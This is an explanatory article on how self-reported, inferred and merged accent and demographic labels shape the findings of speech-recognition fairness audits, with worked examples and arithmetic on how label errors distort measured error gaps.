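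Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with 13 accents and tested the same type of classifier on it. The classifier was 96% accurate on speakers it had heard in training and 43% accurate on new speakers. Random guessing would be about 8% accurate. They then changed the training to make the model ignore who was speaking, which raised accuracy on new speakers to 56%. *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (2026) reports 66%, after converting training recordings into other people's voices so that the classifier could not rely on a few familiar ones.

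These lower scores are much better evidence for the labels than the 97%. A classifier could hardly do five to eight times better than chance on new speakers unless people who chose the same label sounded alike in some way. The scores alone don't explain why the best classifier still disagrees with a third of the labels. The classifier may be weak, some speakers may have chosen a label that doesn't fit their accent, and others may have accents that fit two categories.

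North American accents are among the hardest to separate. In *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS*, a paper on synthetic speech, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2025) call US and Canadian English confusable. They also tested GenAID, the improved classifier by Zhong and colleagues. The speaker's label matched for 89% of the recordings that GenAID classified as American, but for only 21% of those it classified as Canadian.

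### Merging the labels of 11 datasets

*Vox-Profile* describes a classifier based on a much wider range of data. The researchers combined 11 datasets and sorted the accents into three broad groups (North America, the British Isles and everywhere else) and 16 narrow ones. Their best model for narrow accents matched the assigned label for 75.8% of recordings, and for 92.8% when choosing only among the broad groups. Most of its mistakes are therefore probably between accents in the same broad group, such as Scottish and Northern Irish, or Slavic and Germanic.

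The merged labels don't all measure the same thing. Common Voice contributors chose their own labels, while TIMIT's are based on where speakers grew up and L2-ARCTIC's on their first language. The researchers discarded labels like "British" because these don't specify a region, and they put African accents from outside South Africa under "Other", together with Finnish ones. A speaker who could call her accent "British" or "Nigerian" would therefore be excluded if she chose the first label and grouped with Finnish speakers if she chose the second.

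When datasets are combined, a classifier could also partly learn to recognise the dataset instead of the accent, if each dataset has its own microphones and background noise. One of the 11 contains only speakers from the British Isles, and another only Spanish speakers. The researchers added noise to the training recordings, which may reduce this problem. They also prepared the Common Voice data with CommonAccent's code, in which Zhong and colleagues had found the overlapping speakers, so the headline accuracies may be too high.

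VCTK, a collection of read English that was not among the 11 datasets, provides a fairer test. The Vox-Profile classifier was right for 72.6% of its recordings and a CommonAccent classifier for 66.3%, after the researchers mapped both to the same labels.

### The circularity of checking labels with labels

When an auditor checks a self-reported accent with one of these classifiers, the classifier predicts the label that people who sound like the speaker usually choose. If they usually choose a misleading label, the classifier will learn to predict it.

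Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues used a release of Common Voice from before it added a free-text field for accents. A Nigerian contributor who wanted to give an accent had to choose "Other" or an option meant for somewhere else. If many of them chose "England English", a classifier trained on the data would learn to apply that label to two quite different accents. It would then predict "England English" for the next Nigerian who chose it, and the auditor would take the match as independent evidence for the label, even though both reflected the same mistake.

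The circularity matters less for random mistakes. If 5 in 100 Scottish speakers clicked "Welsh" by accident, a classifier would mostly learn from the other 95 and could flag the 5 for checking. It can do this only for people outside its training data, because it may have memorised the labels of those inside. A classifier trained on self-reports can therefore find isolated errors, but it is poor at finding errors shared by a whole group.

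Predicted labels can still be good enough for a coarse comparison. Vox-Profile ran a speech recogniser on VCTK and grouped the speakers once by their real labels and once by the classifier's predictions. Both times, the word error rate was lower for North Americans than for people from the British Isles or elsewhere. But this comparison has only three groups and leaves out recordings for which the classifier was less than 70% confident. Those recordings are likely to over-represent speakers with mixed accents.

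One way to avoid this circularity is to use a model trained on something other than accent labels, such as the language model behind EdAcc's plot or one trained on the locations of radio stations.

### Filtering Common Voice by predicted location

In *Where are you from?*, Foley, Wiesner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the location of the radio station that broadcast a clip of speech. Li Xinyuan and colleagues applied the model to Common Voice because they suspected that many second-language speakers had labelled themselves as American or English. They drew a box on the map for each accent and kept a recording only if its predicted location fell inside the box for the speaker's label.

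| Accent label | Hours before | Hours after | Speakers before | Speakers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 432.5 | 222.7 | 5,218 | 4,335 |
| England | 133.8 | 35.2 | 1,507 | 583 |
| India | 130.7 | 113.1 | 1,254 | 1,171 |
| Germany | 95.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| Canada | 90.4 | 64.8 | 635 | 599 |
| Ireland | 23.8 | 0.8 | 123 | 17 |
| Scotland | 23.0 | 1.5 | 109 | 73 |

The speaker counts are one reason to doubt that half of the American labels and more than nine-tenths of the Scottish ones are wrong. The 95.9 German hours came from just three people, so we can learn almost nothing about German speakers in general from the loss of 99% of those hours.

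In the Scottish data, two-thirds of the speakers kept at least one recording, but 93% of the hours were removed. A few prolific contributors may have lost all their recordings. If not, the model must have classified the same people's accents as Scottish in some sentences and as something else in others. People reading aloud rarely change their accents that much between sentences, so most of these inconsistencies would be the model's errors.

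Li Xinyuan and colleagues also measured the model's precision, which is the share of recordings assigned to a region that came from speakers who had chosen the matching label. On a test set based on CommonAccent, precision was 87% for India and 78% for the US, but 17% for Scotland, 9% for Canada and 3% for Ireland. A separate calculation on Common Voice gives 13% for Canada. Canadians supplied about 9% of the labelled hours, so choosing recordings at random would have been nearly as precise.

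Precision describes only the recordings that a model accepts. To know whether it was right to reject the others, we would need to know how often it misses people who really do sound Scottish, and that would require labels we already trust. But when a model is this bad at finding Scottish speakers, its rejection of a recording is weak evidence against the speaker's claim to be Scottish. GenAID's precision for Scotland was 77% on the same test, which suggests that people with this label share audible features, although GenAID may have been trained on some of the same speakers.

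Another problem is that the researchers calculated the filter's precision from the self-reports it was supposed to correct. The results show how accurate the model is only if those self-reports are reliable. In that case, the model is poor at recognizing Scottish and Canadian accents, and its rejections are weak evidence that a label is wrong.

The radio data also has label errors. For example, a presenter from Leeds who works at a station in Aberdeen trains the model to associate a Yorkshire accent with Scotland. Li Xinyuan and colleagues note that the model's performance depends on which broadcasts were available and is better for Indian and Australian accents than for those of the British Isles.

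Filtering did help with its intended task, training a system to speak with a chosen accent. Listeners rated the plausibility of the system's Australian and Filipino accents about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when it had learned from filtered labels. Its American accents hardly improved, even though the researchers had expected American labels to be among the least reliable. The filter probably kept clearer examples of some accents, which is what a speech synthesiser needs. An auditor also needs less typical speakers, because they use the product too and a recogniser may well make more errors on their speech.

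### Mixed accents and inconsistent labels

Recordings are most useful for finding two kinds of problem. One is a mixed accent, as with the speakers who named both Igbo and Yoruba. If Tolu's recordings fell between the Nigerian and British groups, an auditor would have good reason not to treat her as typical of either. Comparing her recordings one by one, instead of averaging them, would also help show whether she mixes the accents or switches between them.

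The other is inconsistent labelling. Two labels may cover people who sound alike, as "Zulu" and "isiZulu" presumably do, or one label may cover several groups who sound quite different. In a dataset like EdAcc, the auditor can look up the speakers' languages and past homes to find out why, but Common Voice usually lacks this information.

No amount of audio can establish a speaker's true label, because accents blend into one another and people decide where to divide them. Recordings might show that speech changes gradually between Glasgow and Carlisle, for example, but not where "Scottish" should end.

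An auditor also can't tell from an embedding which sounds make two speakers similar. Counting particular sounds, as Sharma did in Southall, takes far more work, but it can show that someone uses a Punjabi "t" with her parents and a British one with her colleagues. An auditor could reserve this analysis for speakers whose labels and embeddings disagree.

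## How grouping choices changed the findings of fairness audits

Few auditors check their labels against the recordings. Most pick an attribute such as race or first language and average the errors for each group. The choice of attribute can change the result even when every label is accurate. In a dataset of American voice commands, recognisers seemed to do worse on native English speakers than on people who had learned English later. This no longer seemed true after a second team examined who the native speakers were.

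### Fair-Speech in 2024

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a dataset Meta built to test speech recognisers on different groups of people. It has about 26,500 recordings by 593 people in the United States, whom Meta paid to give voice commands in their own words. A prompt might ask how they would search for a song or arrange to meet friends. The researchers didn't give them a text to read because people pause differently when reading and may stumble over unfamiliar names.

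Participants reported their age, gender, ethnicity and first language, and whether they considered themselves native English speakers. The paper also compares groups by "geographic variation", but those groups are three income bands, which Meta calls "socio-economic background" in its description of the dataset. Fair-Speech has no accent label, so an auditor interested in accents has to use ethnicity or first language as a stand-in.

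Veliche and colleagues tested two sizes of OpenAI's Whisper and two recognisers that they had trained on social media videos. The table shows word error rates for the larger recogniser of each kind:

| Group | Speakers | Whisper large-v2 | Meta's video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 482 | 6.11% | 4.66% |
| Other first languages | 111 | 3.78% | 4.71% |
| Women | 321 | 3.86% | 3.82% |
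| Men | 272 | 7.91% | 5.75% |
| Aged 31–45 | 285 | 7.48% | 5.16% |
| Aged 46–65 | 129 | 3.65% | 4.62% |
| Black or African American | 180 | 9.52% | 4.90% |
| White | 124 | 3.96% | 4.03% |

Whisper's error rate was about 60% higher for native speakers than for everyone else. The paper reports that this gap, as a share of the higher error rate, is larger for the bigger version of Whisper (46.8%) than for the smaller one (41.0%). But the 46.8% appears to be a mistake. The error rates in the table give 38.1%, so the relative gap is slightly smaller for the bigger version.

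The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between individual speakers. It estimated that the error rate of Meta's video model was 18% lower for non-native speakers than for native speakers, with a margin of error from 6% to 29%. The plain averages in the table are almost equal, but slightly higher for non-native speakers. The two results can differ in this way if a recogniser does very badly on a few non-native speakers, because they raise the plain average more than they affect the estimate for a typical speaker.

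Veliche and colleagues looked at one attribute at a time. They noticed that men made far more of the Black group's recordings than women did, and warned readers to take such imbalances into account. But to explain why recognisers did worse on men, they cited a sociolinguistic theory that women speak in a more standard way, and did not check how much of the difference came from the mix of ethnic groups.

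### Comparing people who differ in one respect

Herron and colleagues ran this check in 2026 on Whisper-medium, wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, three recognisers that date from 2020 to 2022. They discarded noisy recordings and extreme outliers, and averaged by speaker first.

Comparing groups by one attribute at a time gave much the same results as the 2024 paper, and three of these results looked suspicious. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than those just younger or older, although voices change little in middle age. Men had about twice the error rate of women, a much larger difference than in similar studies. And several groups with other first languages had error rates significantly below average, while native English speakers did not.

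Herron and colleagues then compared only groups that matched on every recorded attribute except one. To study gender, for example, they could compare low-income Black men aged 31 to 45 whose first language was English with Black women of the same age group, income and first language. They repeated this for the other combinations in the data and tested whether the average difference was zero.

The differences by age and gender disappeared, but ethnicity still mattered. Error rates were higher for Black speakers and lower for white speakers than for otherwise similar people.

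First language was harder to isolate because nearly all the native Mandarin speakers were Asian and nearly all the native Spanish speakers were Hispanic. Herron and colleagues therefore split only the native English speakers by ethnicity. All three recognisers did worse on Black native English speakers than on any other group. The other native English speakers had no consistent advantage or disadvantage.

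The 2024 figures allow a rough check on a newer version of Whisper, large-v2. If all the Black participants were native English speakers, they made about 36% of the native group's recordings. Leaving them out would reduce the model's error rate for native speakers from 6.1% to about 4.2%, compared with 3.8% for non-native speakers. The gap would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to about 0.4, which is much smaller than the 1.5% error rate that Meta estimates for its human transcripts.

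The label "native" was probably accurate for nearly everyone who had it, but it was misleading because the group contained people with very different error rates and Black speakers made up a large share of it. The re-analysis suggests that a company trying to improve its recogniser should collect more speech from Black Americans. A company that knew only the 2024 comparison might instead conclude that its recogniser already worked well for people with foreign accents and needed to improve for native speakers in general.

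The difference between women and men vanished only on average. Women had much higher error rates in some of the matched groups, and men did in others. Matching on several attributes also produces very small groups. Whisper's worst result was for one group of Native Hawaiians, although Native Hawaiians as a whole did much better than Black speakers. Fair-Speech has only 22 people in its Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander category, so a group that also matched on age, gender, income and first language can have had only a few members. Herron and colleagues warn that results at this level of detail are more likely to be wrong.

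Their removal of outliers is also debatable. They attribute some speakers' average error rates of above 100% to something peculiar to those speakers, not to the recogniser in general. That may be right, and one broken microphone can distort a small group's average. But a recogniser may also fail completely on someone because of their accent, and a fairness audit should detect that. Reporting the results with and without outliers would let readers judge.

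### Race and dialect density

Ethnicity is only a stand-in for how people speak. Some of the 180 Black participants may use many features of African American English and others hardly any, but Fair-Speech doesn't record how much each participant uses them. An earlier, better-known audit measured this directly.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It matched 2,141 short interview clips of Black speakers with the same number of clips of white speakers by age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

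The averages understate how often the systems failed badly. They got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

The researchers then looked at where each interview had taken place. For Black speakers, they also took a random sample of 50 clips from each site and counted features of African American English, both in pronunciation and in grammar. Dividing this count by the number of words gives the dialect density:

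| Interview site | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | Not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | Not measured |

A density of 0.19 means about one feature for every five words, and 0.047 means about one for every 21. If the researchers had interviewed Black speakers only in Rochester, they would have found almost no difference from the white speakers in Sacramento. If they had interviewed Black speakers only in Princeville, they would have found a larger difference than the one they reported, even though the label "Black" would have been correct for everyone in both groups.

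This design also made it hard to separate the effect of race from the effects of regional accent and recording conditions. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, and the two groups' interviews came from separate collections. The comparison of the three eastern sites is more convincing because all the speakers there were Black and their interviews came from the same collection, yet error rates still rose with dialect density. But 13 people are too few to represent Black residents of Rochester, and Koenecke and colleagues say they can't tell whether the pattern would hold more generally.

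They also tested whether pronunciation or wording caused the errors. The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. Three language models, which predict the next word in a text, predicted the Black speakers' wording slightly better overall than the white speakers', although they did worse on a typical construction such as "he a pastor" than on "he's a pastor". The gap in error rates was just as large when Black and white speakers had used identical short phrases. The systems therefore seem to have failed mainly on the sound of the speech.

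Dialect density combines pronunciation and grammar in a single measure. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) instead applies a phonetic error rate to recordings from the Pacific Northwest, linking transcription errors to individual pronunciation features that linguists have documented. This gives developers specific problems to fix, but it requires expert work, which may be why most auditors still rely on the race label alone.

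### Birthplace and first language

Auditors comparing speakers from around the world can't count dialect features in the same way, since each variety of English has its own. In *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022) relied on facts about speakers' lives. In 2021, they had Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services transcribe recordings of 2,713 people from the Speech Accent Archive, who were born in 171 countries and had 212 first languages.

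They scored the transcripts by word information lost (WIL), which, unlike word error rate, can't exceed 100%:

$$\text{WIL} = 1 - \frac{H^2}{(H+S+D)(H+S+I)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of words the system got right, and the other letters mean the same as in word error rate. For the TIMIT sentence with one error of each kind and nine words right, WIL is 33% and word error rate is 27%.

On average, WIL was 14 percentage points lower for people whose first language was English than for other speakers. The difference was 17 points for Google, 14 for Amazon and 11 for Microsoft. Among the ten most common first languages in the data, the services did best on English, followed by Dutch and German, and worst on Mandarin, Spanish and Russian.

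The audit described so far gives each speaker one label, but the archive also records when and how people learned English, and whether and for how long they have lived in an English-speaking country. DiChristofano and colleagues included these facts in a regression with age, sex, first language and birthplace. All three services made more errors on people who had started speaking English later, and fewer on people who had lived in an English-speaking country or whose first language was Germanic.

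English is a Germanic language, but the regression has a separate term for it. Amazon's and Google's systems transcribed native English speakers significantly less accurately than speakers of other Germanic languages who had the same values for the other variables. This suggests that learning English early, birthplace and residence account for much of the advantage that a simple comparison would credit to being a native speaker. It doesn't mean that Dutch people are easier to transcribe than Americans.

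Even with all this information, the regression explained only a quarter to a third of the variation in speakers' scores. The rest presumably reflects individual voices, recording quality and features of pronunciation that no questionnaire captures. Similarly, three of the Dutch students in Utrecht pronounced /s/ differently from the others even though their histories matched.

The researchers were most interested in politics, so they recorded whether each speaker's birth country belonged to NATO, as a measure of its alignment with the United States. All three services did better on people born in member countries. For Amazon, the effect was equivalent to lowering a WIL of 25% to about 19%. The researchers interpreted this as a link between speech technology and American power.

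The measured difference is well supported, but the paper's explanation for it is much less so. NATO membership leaves out close American allies such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Most NATO members are European, so the label may also reflect how schools teach English, how much European-accented speech the companies trained on, or similarities between languages that a single "Germanic" category misses. An auditor could label the group "born in Europe or North America" and include almost the same speakers, but the finding would sound quite different.

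This regression would classify Tolu as born in a country outside NATO, speaking English from the start, and having spent most of her life in English-speaking countries. This describes her better than "Nigerian" or "native" alone. But the regression would still predict more errors for her because of her birthplace, even if she learned her present accent in London.

Most people in the archive had lived in the United States, so the researchers used each service's American setting. They also ran Google's service with all 16 of its English settings, including those for India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and kept the best result for each speaker. The gap between native and non-native speakers fell only from 17 points to 14. No real user could get results this good, because picking the best transcript requires knowing what the person said. Asking users for their country and choosing the setting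 to match would therefore have done little to narrow the gap, at least with Google's 2021 system.

### Two meanings of "Asian"

The same label can also refer to different people. *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings of 1,038 people in the United States reading commands for a music player. The speakers chose their own categories. Six of the eight "dialectal regions" are parts of the United States and are for native speakers. The other two, "LatinX" and "Asian", are for non-native speakers from Latin America and Asia.

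The "Asian" category, which Herron and colleagues criticise for combining South and East Asia, has 32 people in the test set. It could include someone from Chennai who attended an English-medium school from the age of four and someone from Seoul who rarely spoke English before moving to Texas. If a voice assistant worked very well for one of them and very badly for the other, the average of their results could look ordinary. Sekkat and colleagues acknowledge they expect variation within each group.

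Fair-Speech uses the category "Asian, South Asian or Asian American", which includes people who grew up in California speaking only English. The category had the lowest error rate of any group with Whisper large-v2, at 3.7%. An audit using Sonos might find that a recogniser does badly on "Asian" speakers while one using Fair-Speech finds that it does well on them, and both findings could be correct.

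Sekkat and colleagues counted a command as correct only if the system identified the intended action and every detail, such as the artist and song, instead of using word error rate. This is closer to what users care about, because a system can miss "please" and still play the right song. They report significant differences by age, region and ethnicity. But only 98 of the 1,038 speakers have an ethnicity label, so nobody can check whether ethnicity explains the regional differences among the other speakers.

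Their statistical tests also treat every recording as independent. The 32 Asian speakers made 5,228 recordings, and counting each one as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than a sample of 32 people can justify.

Researchers have since grouped the same speakers in different ways to suit their purposes. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) keeps all eight categories. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) merges the six American regions into a single "Native" group and drops everyone aged 55 or over, on the grounds that this age group is too varied. The merged group would have 484 people in the original test set, compared with 56 for "LatinX" and 32 for "Asian". Merging the regions simplifies the comparison between native and non-native speakers,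 but the comparison could no longer reveal a problem that affected only Southerners.

### Synthetic voices with assigned accents

An auditor can avoid most of these complications by using computer-generated voices. In September 2026, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi) audited two models that hold spoken conversations, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. It used 24 generated voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. The researchers told Google's speech synthesiser which accent to produce, so nobody had to report one.

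All 24 voices read the same 120 short texts in four speaking styles, and the models answered a question about each text. This gave 11,520 trials per model. The table shows how often the answers were correct:

| Accent given to the voice | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

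The gaps between the highest and lowest scores were 5.7 and 4.8 percentage points, with both models answering wrongly about 1.9 times as often for a Mandarin accent as for a General American one. Gaps between age bands were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points.

This design removes the imbalances that caused problems in Fair-Speech. Each accent has equal numbers of male and female voices and of young, middle-aged and older voices, and no group has harder texts or worse microphones. But "Mandarin-accented" here means whatever one synthesiser produces when prompted for a Mandarin accent. The voice might exaggerate some features, leave out others, or sound slightly unnatural in a way that causes the models to make errors. People checked 8% of the recordings and largely agreed about the gender, age and accent they heard, which shows that the accents were recognisable but not that they were typical.

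Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this problem but point out that OpenAI's model also had a gap, so the result can't come only from Google's model responding to Google's own synthetic speech. That is a fair argument, but both models received the same 24 voices, and an unclear voice could cause errors in both. The researchers also regenerated about 3% of the recordings because their automatic transcripts had too many errors. If these were mostly in the harder accents, replacing them would have understated the gaps.

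For ten other speech models, the audit found that the differences between groups of synthetic voices closely matched those between groups of real people. But it didn't test gpt-realtime-2 or gemini-3.1-flash-live on real people with these accents. The audit is good evidence that these two recent products respond less accurately to certain kinds of voice. However, the figure of 5.7 points is a poor estimate of the gap a Mandarin speaker in San Francisco would experience, and there is no synthetic voice for someone like Tolu, whose accent could combine features from several places.

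### Gaps between varieties since 2021

Evidence from real speakers, which runs to the end of 2025, shows that accent gaps have lasted. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, including several versions of Whisper and systems from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. It used four collections of recordings, divided into eight datasets by task. Most labels are first languages, so "Vietnamese English" means English spoken by someone whose first language is Vietnamese. One dataset uses regions of Britain and Ireland instead.

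In each dataset, the researchers compared a standard American or southern British accent with the variety that had the highest average error rate. The gap in error rates, averaged over the 16 systems, ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. One of these was the British and Irish dataset, where the gap had widened back to about 9 points by the most recent release.

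The sizes of these gaps depend heavily on how the researchers grouped speakers. One collection has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five people per language. The worst of 21 groups this small tends to be one that happens to include a few people who are particularly hard to transcribe, which exaggerates the gap. All the Irish speakers were men, while half the recordings from southern England were by women, so part of the "Irish" gap could be a gender gap. One dataset of unscripted speech had no native speakers, so one of the researchers supplied a single recording to represent North American English, and every gap in that dataset depends on it. EdAcc's audit had similarly few speakers per variety.

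The labels are better suited to testing whether the gaps are closing. Every system transcribed the same recordings, so a mislabelled or unusual speaker stayed in the same group from 2021 to 2025. If newer systems were steadily improving on all the less common accents, the gaps should have shrunk even with badly chosen groups.

Metzger and colleagues also report cases where a later system did far worse than an earlier one. In the most extreme case, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. But MMS is a different company's product with a different purpose, and nobody using Whisper would have received it as an update. The comparison still shows that developers can release a recogniser that fails on some accents. The paper suggests that they may not notice because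 only 12 of the 61 benchmark tests they reported for these systems took any account of accents.

### When a coarse label is enough

Most of these audits would have been more informative with finer labels. But a rough label can still reveal a serious problem, as one did in a 2026 British study of software that screens people for dementia.

Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, studied an online system called CognoMemory. A virtual interviewer asks 14 questions, such as what has been in the news recently, and a classifier uses the answers to judge whether someone is healthy, has mild cognitive impairment or has dementia. The researchers compared people who spoke only English with people who spoke English in addition to another main language, whom they recruited through community centres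 in Sheffield and Bradford. Everyone in the comparison was healthy, so any other diagnosis was a false positive:

| Group | People | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, aged 40–55 | 163 | 12% |
| Monolingual, aged 80 or over | 56 | 16% |
| Chinese | 47 | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 35% |
| Somali | 54 | 37% |

Overall, the classifier wrongly flagged 33.2% of multilingual speakers, about 2.5 times the 13.2% rate for monolingual speakers. This happened even though the training data included healthy people from each group, which should have helped the classifier recognise other healthy members.

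"Multilingual" is a broad label that covers Somali, Cantonese and Punjabi speakers, so it provides little information about anyone's accent. But all four multilingual groups had higher false positive rates than both monolingual groups, so merging them didn't hide a group that the system served well. Splitting them further by language would have left perhaps a dozen people in some groups and made the result less certain. The broad comparison was enough for a clinic deciding whether to use the system. A false positive can lead to weeks of worry and unnecessary tests, and the clinic can reject the system for that reason without knowing which features of an accent cause the errors.

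Pahar and colleagues tested three speech recognisers and found no statistically significant difference in word error rate between the language groups, although Whisper's rate was 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers. They had human transcripts for only a quarter of the participants, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the recognisers worked equally well for every group.

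The broad label is much less useful for finding the cause. The classifiers that used transcripts treated the two groups significantly differently, while those that used the sound of people's voices did not. When talking about the news and their school days, South Asian participants often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore, and healthy monolingual participants mentioned British prime ministers. A classifier trained mostly on monolingual speakers may have learned that naming prime ministers is a sign of good memory. If so, a developer who collected a wider range of accents would not be addressing the cause.

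Recruitment may also have contributed. Some multilingual participants took the test in busy community centres with other people talking nearby, and needed help from staff. The study gives no reason to think that the system would misjudge a Welsh speaker from Gwynedd, although she is multilingual too. The study also had no multilingual participants with dementia, because those the researchers approached didn't know enough English to complete the test. It therefore can't show how often the system would miss dementia in these communities.

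Splitting the South Asian group by city revealed a difference that the overall rate had hidden. The two subgroups had similar numbers of false positives, but the classifier diagnosed dementia in 25% of the Sheffield group and only 7% of the Bradford group, where it more often chose mild impairment. Pahar and colleagues connect this to the difference between South and West Yorkshire accents. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their method. The predictions came from language models that read only transcripts, so an accent could affect them only by causing transcription errors. With about 50 people in each city, the difference could also come from who happened to visit each community centre.

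## How wrong, merged and missing labels distort a measured gap

The broad label "multilingual" was good enough for auditing CognoMemory because the groups under it were so alike, but an auditor seldom knows this in advance. Some arithmetic shows how a bad label can make an error gap look smaller or larger than it is.

### Random mistakes

Suppose an audit compares two accents, A and B, and the recogniser's true average error rates for them are $a$ and $b$. Of the speakers labelled A, a share $p$ really belong there and the rest belong in B. Of the speakers labelled B, a share $q$ really belong there and the rest belong in A. Suppose too that the mistakes are unrelated to the recogniser's errors, so that within each true group it does equally well on people with right and wrong labels. The audit then measures these averages:

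$$\text{labelled A: } pa + (1-p)b \qquad \text{labelled B: } qb + (1-q)a$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{observed gap} = (p + q - 1)(b - a)$$

If the true error rates are 10% for A and 25% for B, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the audit measures 11.5% for A and 20.5% for B, so a gap of 15 percentage points appears as 9. If $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, both labelled groups contain the same mixture of people and the gap disappears. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved the same result for a general class of fairness measures.

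Because $p$ and $q$ are shares of the people who have each label, a few mistakes in a large group can make a small group's label much less accurate. Suppose a dataset has 900 American and 100 Nigerian speakers, and 5% of the Americans click "Nigerian" by accident. Every Nigerian speaker has the right label, but 45 of the 145 people labelled Nigerian are American. That makes $q$ about 0.69, and the measured gap is almost a third smaller than the true gap.

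With more than two accents, even random labelling mistakes can widen a measured gap. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for American speakers, 12% for speakers from England and 25% for Nigerian speakers. If a fifth of the people labelled "England English" are Nigerian, that group's measured error rate rises to 14.6%, and its gap with the American group grows from 2 to 4.6 percentage points.

### Labels that depend on fluency

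People don't choose accent labels at random, so the mistakes may well be related to the recogniser's errors. Suppose an audit has 100 native US speakers with an error rate of 10% and 40 L2 speakers, of whom 20 have an error rate of 12% and 20 have one of 30%. The L2 average is 21%, so the true gap is 11 points. The table shows what happens if 20 of the L2 speakers call their accent American:

| L2 speakers who write "American" | "American" group | "L2" group | Gap |
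|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 21.0% | 11.0 points |
| Ten from each half | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 points |
| The 20 with an error rate of 12% | 10.3% | 30.0% | 19.7 points |
| The 20 with an error rate of 30% | 13.3% | 12.0% | −1.3 points |

The last three rows have the same number of wrong labels. Random labelling mistakes shrink the measured gap a little, as the formula predicts. If the L2 speakers whom the recogniser transcribes most accurately call themselves American, the gap nearly doubles, because only the speakers who are hardest to transcribe keep the L2 label. If the L2 speakers it transcribes least accurately call themselves American instead, the recogniser appears to do slightly better on L2 speakers than on Americans.

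The third row is plausible because fluency can affect both the label and the errors. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) reports that all five recognisers it tested made fewer errors on L2 speakers with better English. A small version of Whisper got nearly 17% of words wrong for speakers at an elementary level and under 8% for advanced speakers. An L2 speaker who uses English all day and rarely has to repeat herself may well label her accent "American".

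A speaker's sense of identity could produce the case in the fourth row. For example, a man who moved to Ohio forty years ago may feel American and still have a strong accent. None of the studies of self-described accents measured how often either happens, so an auditor can't assume that wrong labels make a reported gap too small.

Labels that a researcher infers can exaggerate a gap when the clue used to infer them also affects the outcome. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) give the example of a bank that approves every loan in a rich neighbourhood and none in a poor one. Of 100 people from one race, 70 live in the rich neighbourhood, compared with 30 of 100 from the other, so the true gap in approvals is 40 points. An auditor who guesses race from the neighbourhood labels 70% of people correctly but finds a gap of 100 points. Mislabelling 30% of people at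 random would instead have shrunk the gap to 16 points. A speech audit that inferred accents from speakers' countries could exaggerate a gap in the same way if cheap phones were more common in some countries and caused more recognition errors.

### Merging groups

A merged group's error rate depends on the mix of speakers in the dataset. Suppose a recogniser gets 8% of words wrong for Singaporean speakers and 32% for Vietnamese speakers, and a dataset labels them all "Southeast Asian". With 30 Singaporeans and 10 Vietnamese, the group's average is 14%. With 10 Singaporeans and 30 Vietnamese, it is 26%. If the comparison group's error rate is 10%, an audit would report a gap of 4 points with the first mix and 16 with the second, for the same recogniser. The 4-point gap would also hide the 32% error rate for Vietnamese speakers.

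If the auditor still has the finer labels and knows each subgroup's share of the product's users, weighting the subgroups by those shares solves the first problem. Only reporting the subgroups separately solves the second.

An audit that looks at one attribute at a time also merges people. A recogniser can have similar average errors for every accent, and for men and women, but make more errors for women with one particular accent. Tomar (2025) discusses this problem, usually called "fairness gerrymandering", in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*

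Merging is harmless when there is no reason to expect the subgroups to differ. Herron and colleagues suggest putting all middle-aged speakers in one group for this reason, and the case for merging "Zulu" and "isiZulu" is even clearer because both name the same language. Herron and colleagues also accept an "other" group when some categories have too few speakers to test, but warn that it erases the differences between those speakers. An auditor can test whether "other" speakers do worse on average, but a developer would not know from the result whose speech to collect.

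### Leaving people out

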